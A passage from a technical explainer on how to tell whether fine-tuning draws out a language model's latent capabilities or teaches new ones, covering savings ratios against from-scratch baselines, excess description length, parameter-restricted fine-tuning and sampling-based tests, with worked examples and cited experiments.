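An error in P changes the break-even number by the same factor. If the pretraining figure in the 7-billion-parameter example could be three times too high or too low, the break-even number could be anywhere from 190 to 1,700 tasks. The result of counting all of P against a single task is much less sensitive to such errors. Training from scratch would still take less compute unless the estimate of P were more than about 570 times too high.

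It can also be unclear what P should include when a language model was pretrained by distillation. Busbridge and colleagues list several families of such models, among them Google's Gemma and Gemini. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model had been distilled on its 2 trillion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, which had also been trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the formula for distillation compute, running the teacher would add 2.8 × 10²³ operations and training it another 8.4 × 10²³. Counting both would raise P from 8.4 × 10²² to 1.2 × 10²⁴, and the break-even number from about 570 tasks to 8,100.

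## What can be done when the fresh model cannot reach the target or cannot be trained?

To calculate a savings ratio, the tester must know how much training the fresh model took to reach the target level. There is no such amount if the fresh model stops improving before reaching the target or is too expensive to train. The tester can then report a limit on the saving or use a measure that involves only the pretrained model.

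### Why a fresh model may never get there

The fresh model may be too small. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated that language models can store at most about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a target requires a billion bits of facts, a fresh model needs at least 500 million parameters, however long it trains.

Too little data has the same effect, as it did for He and colleagues' fresh detector when it had only 1,000 training images.

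Some tasks also require knowledge that the task examples don't contain. Suppose the fine-tuning set has 1,000 medical questions with answers, and the test covers diseases that none of them mention. A pretrained model may have learned about those diseases in pretraining and use the examples mainly to learn the question format. A fresh model can learn only from the examples, so it would need questions covering most of medicine, and probably a lot of ordinary English too.

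Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, report an experiment in which the baseline never reached the target loss. They pretrained 91-million-parameter models on children's stories labelled with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them on stories with twists again. Their filtered-pretraining baseline was a model pretrained without twist stories. The loss of the models originally pretrained on twist stories fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the baseline never reached.

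### Reporting a lower bound

If fine-tuning reaches the target with F examples or steps, and the fresh model still hasn't reached it after B, then

savings ratio > B / F

Jain and colleagues report results for up to 3,000 steps, so the ratio at that loss is above 10 if the fine-tuned model took 300 steps and above 100 if it took 30.

They also counted how many of the generated stories had a twist. One of their fine-tuned models started at the same score as the baseline, so the two are easy to compare.

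| Steps of training on twist stories | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that once knew twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Baseline pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

For a target of 50%, the first model needed at most 30 steps and the baseline more than 300, so the ratio is above 10. For a target of 80%, only the baseline reached it, so the ratio is below 1. The second result may be due to chance. All the percentages in this experiment are close to multiples of 1/16, which suggests each was measured on 16 stories. If so, 75% and 81% differ by a single story.

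A lower bound depends on the tester's budget. Training a stuck fresh model for twice as long doubles the bound, even though the tester has learned nothing new about the pretrained weights. The tester should give B and F separately and state whether the fresh model was still improving when training stopped. "More than 80, still improving" suggests a finite ratio somewhat above 80, while "more than 80, no improvement since 20,000 examples" suggests that this fresh model will never reach the target.

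The bound also applies only to the fresh model the tester trained. Amos and colleagues' transformer, for example, learned the larger path-tracing task only with self-pretraining. A large bound against a poor baseline is weak evidence of a latent capability, and it is worth also reporting the ratio at the highest level both models reached.

### Why extrapolation is risky

Fitting a curve to the fresh model's results can be an unreliable way to calculate where it would have reached the target. Suppose that fine-tuning reaches a loss of 0.25 with 1,000 examples, while the fresh model's loss falls from 1.00 with 10,000 examples to 0.66 with 80,000. The table shows three curves fitted to these invented results. They differ only in the floor, the loss that remains with unlimited data.

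| Floor | Loss at 20,000 | Loss at 40,000 | Examples needed for 0.25 | Savings ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.871 | 0.758 | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.865 | 0.753 | 335 million | 335,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.861 | 0.749 | never | none |

The curves differ by at most about 0.01 at the measured points, a gap that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. The measurements support a ratio above 80, but any more precise figure depends on which curve is chosen.

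Forecasts from a curve of the wrong shape can also all err in the same direction. *Seer* (2026) reports on an attempt to predict learning curves in three domains from 100 classified examples. With logistic curves, all 90 predictions were too high. If a forecast overrates the fresh model in this way, the saving from fine-tuning looks smaller than it is.

Short extrapolations can be accurate. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five AI models as they learned from practice on 134 tasks and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's average score over the first 6.5 hours. The curves predicted scores up to hour 12 with a typical error of under 1 point on a 100-point scale. But the forecast covered less than one doubling of time, and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out most irregularities. In the example above, reaching the target would take 7 to 12 doublings on a single task.

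### Counting the bits that fine-tuning adds

Excess description length, or EDL, measures how much information the model picks up from the fine-tuning data, and needs no fresh model. Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues define it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*:

MDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the average test loss after training. MDL stands for minimum description length.

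The definition comes from data compression. Suppose two people have identical copies of the starting model and the same training program. One has the correct answers and sends them to the other in order, and both update their copies after each answer. Sending an answer takes as many bits as the model's current loss on it, and MDL is the total number of bits sent. Sending n new answers with the fully trained model would still take n · L_test bits. MDL minus this amount is what the model absorbed from the data and can use on new examples.

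Take two hypothetical models that start with the same loss and train on four examples.

| | Model A, bits | Model B, bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on example 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Loss on example 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Loss on example 3 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Loss on example 4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| MDL | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Test loss after training | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| EDL | 5.6 − 4 × 0.3 = 4.4 | 11.6 − 4 × 2.7 = 0.8 |

Model B has the lower EDL only because it has hardly learned the task yet. If it needs 1,000 examples to get its test loss down to 0.3, with an average loss of 1.5 along the way, its EDL is 1,000 × (1.5 − 0.3) = 1,200 bits, compared with 4.4 bits for model A. Like the savings ratio, EDL should be compared only when both models reach the same target level.

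EDL has a clear advantage over counting training steps because memorising random labels adds nothing to it on average. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell almost to zero in experiments when they shuffled the labels.

They also explain how one example can be enough. Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways of responding to a task, and only one of them answers "yes" to the first question. If "yes" is correct, that answer takes 3 bits to send and rules out the other seven ways. Donoway and colleagues overstate this, however, when they write that a label with little entropy (uncertainty) can share log m bits of mutual information with the choice among m rules. Mutual information is an average and can't exceed the entropy of either quantity, so a yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit on average. An example that provides much more must have a surprising answer or a long one.

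The way EDL changes with the size of the dataset may also separate elicitation (bringing out a latent capability) from teaching a new one. In a simplified model of teaching, a task has K separate concepts, and knowing a concept lowers the loss on its examples by Δ bits. The average EDL per example is then

EDL / n = (KΔ / n) · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

EDL per example rises at first, peaks at about n = 1.79K, where n is the number of examples and K is the number of concepts, and then falls because further examples mostly repeat known concepts. With 100 concepts, the peak comes at about 180 examples. In elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start.

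But with K = 1, the same formula peaks before the second example, so a tester would see only the fall. The two patterns may be one curve with its peak in different places, and a tester whose smallest dataset is already past the peak could mistake teaching for elicitation. Learning the answer format can also distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

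*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied EDL to several families of language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference between elicitation and teaching to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

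### Limiting how much of the model can change

A tester can also restrict the number of parameters that fine-tuning may adjust. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, did this with randomly chosen parameters. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the pretrained and the fully fine-tuned model each restricted run closed:

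gap recovered = (restricted score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if a model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after it, a run that recovered half the gap would score 50%. Recovery followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

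The small parameter counts limit what fine-tuning can have added. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, enough for only two of the 704-bit random sequences that Tan and colleagues used. That is too little for a detailed new body of knowledge, but enough for a simple rule or a preference for one answer format. Recovering half of the gap therefore doesn't show that the model already had half of the skill.

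It is also unclear how many parameters count as few. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained a tiny network to recognise handwritten digits by adjusting only 1,912 numbers, which a fixed random map spread over all 6,634 parameters. The network reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 93.4% when every parameter could change. It presumably had no earlier training on images, so a couple of thousand adjustable numbers may be enough to learn an easy skill from scratch.

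### Was the behaviour already within reach?

Li and Liu propose a test based on what a model can produce before fine-tuning. They borrow the idea of free energy from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and disorder. Let p₀(y) be the pretrained model's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) the probability after training. Training then minimises

average energy of the answers + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

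Good answers have low energy, KL measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(−energy(y) / β)

so training multiplies the old probabilities by new weights. In reinforcement learning, energy is the negative of the reward. For two answers a and b with rewards R_a and R_b,

ln(q_a / q_b) = ln(p₀_a / p₀_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β

Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 1 in 1,000 and that of a common wrong answer is 1 in 2. The first term on the right is then −6.2. If the reward for the correct answer is one unit higher and β is 0.2, the total is −1.2, and the wrong answer is still about three times as likely as the correct one. If β is 0.1, the total is 3.8, and the correct answer is 44 times as likely as the wrong one. A benchmark score could therefore jump from near zero to near perfect even though the model could already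 produce every correct answer.

Li and Liu call such a change elicitation. They reserve "creation" for training that expands what they call accessible support, the behaviours a model can practically produce within a given budget. They describe four cases:

- The model already behaves as desired most of the time, and training makes this more reliable.
- The behaviour is rare but turns up when the model makes many attempts, and training makes it common.
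- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps, so reaching it takes search, tools or feedback along the way.
- The behaviour is out of reach without new information or a different model.

To tell the second case from the last two, a tester can sample the pretrained model many times. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. The test works best for long answers that are hard to guess, because ten random guesses at a question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right answer.

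Sampling can also miss capabilities that fine-tuning would uncover. Lee and colleagues' bilingual network no longer showed its Korean after imitation training but relearned it quickly. Sampling would probably have failed to produce Korean, so by that test teaching it again would count as creation, whereas by a savings comparison the Korean would count as latent.

*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves that measuring how a model responds to a little training provides information that its present scores can't. Suppose two models have the same scores, but the same small amount of training raises one by 10 points and the other by 2. Any forecast based on the scores alone must predict the same gain for both, so it will be wrong by at least 4 points for one of them.

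### What counts as little?

All of these measures depend on more than the model and the task. In the four-example calculation, suppose model A had a lower learning rate and its losses were 3.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2. Extra passes over the same examples could still bring the test loss down to 0.3, but EDL would be 8.4 − 1.2 = 7.2 bits instead of 4.4. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence because training methods differ in efficiency, and they advise keeping the method fixed in comparisons. The number of parameters needed to close a gap presumably depends on the training settings too. Li and Liu write that accessible support is relative to the model, the sampling method, how answers are scored and the compute budget, and they don't offer a single way to estimate it.

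A tester also needs a reference for judging whether 4 bits, 100 parameters or 1,000 attempts is a small amount. Donoway and colleagues give a rough scale for fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of the network. These methods began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. They describe these thresholds as empirical and the theory behind them as an open question.

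The scale may not hold for easier or harder tasks. A simple skill might take any network only 50 bits to learn, so 50 bits would look like elicitation even in a model that had never learned the skill. Testers can check for this by measuring EDL on the same task for a network without the skill, which is a good reason to train some kind of fresh model if they can. If the fresh model fails to reach the target, its EDL at a lower target can still show how hard the first part of the task is.

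### Testing the baselines on known capabilities

So far, every choice of baseline has rested on an argument about what the comparison should measure. Models whose capabilities are known in advance would allow a direct test, and Jain and colleagues built such models.

In their main experiment, a network with about 3 million parameters learned to count letters in strings from an artificial grammar. Most of the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter a, and some were about b. The researchers fine-tuned the network to count b only, which could leave it unable to count a. They then trained it to count a again and recorded how many steps this took.

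The control was a network that started from random weights, learned to count b, and then learned to count a. It could already read the strings and count before it learned to count a, so it was probably harder to beat than a network with random weights. The control took about 4,500 steps.

| Share of pretraining questions about b | Steps to count a again | Savings ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% or 30% | 100 to 1,000 | 4.5 to 45 |
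| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1.5 |

The ratios are probably somewhat too high. The control took 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, while the lower figures for the fine-tuned networks are for when they began to do well. The control also reached perfect accuracy only at the higher of the two learning rates.

All of these networks had learned to count a in pretraining, but a ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence that the last group had. Separate evidence suggests that the ability survived in at least some of the networks. In those fine-tuned at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored most of the ability to count a. At the higher rate, tests of internal activity found less of this ability, so some of the extra steps may reflect real damage.

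An appendix adds the plain from-scratch control, a network with random weights that learned to count a directly. In that experiment, the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned the pretrained networks to give wrong answers, and these still recovered faster than both controls. For the stories, the control was the model pretrained without twists. Jain and colleagues used three kinds of baseline, though never all three on one task, to show that fine-tuning leaves capabilities in place. They didn't ask which baseline gives the most trustworthy ratio.

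A test of that question would have to cover several tasks. On any one task, changing the baseline changes only the numerator of the savings ratio, so it multiplies every model's ratio by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. The baseline matters when a tester wants one cutoff for both easy and hard tasks. In an invented case, the fresh copy needs 2,000 examples for the easy task and 400,000 for the hard one, while the filtered-pretraining baseline needs 400 and 20,000.

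| Task | Capability in the model | Examples needed | Ratio, fresh copy | Ratio, filtered pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | present | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Easy | absent | 400 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard | present | 1,000 | 400 | 20 |
| Hard | absent | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |

With the fresh copy as the baseline, a model can have a ratio of 20 whether or not it has the capability, so no cutoff can separate models that have it from models that don't. Any cutoff between 1 and 4 separates them if the filtered baseline is used instead. The example favours the filtered baseline, because the models without the capability learn exactly as fast as it does. In a real test, the researchers would have to build those models separately, with different random weights and different filters.

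They would also need models that had permanently lost a capability. Jain and colleagues show one way to make them. They used a tool called Tracr to write a counting program directly into a network's weights, so the capability was certain to be there at the start. The network could still recover it with very gentle training after fine-tuning at a moderate learning rate, but not after fine-tuning at a rate ten times as high.

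Nobody appears to have run such a test on competing baselines. *The Elicitation Game* trained language models with hidden capabilities, but used them to compare methods of bringing those capabilities out. In the closest equivalent for EDL, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and then measured how much information a related task required. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of 10 to 100. The same pairs of models, with and without that training, could be used to compare from-scratch baselines if someone trained the fresh models to go with them.
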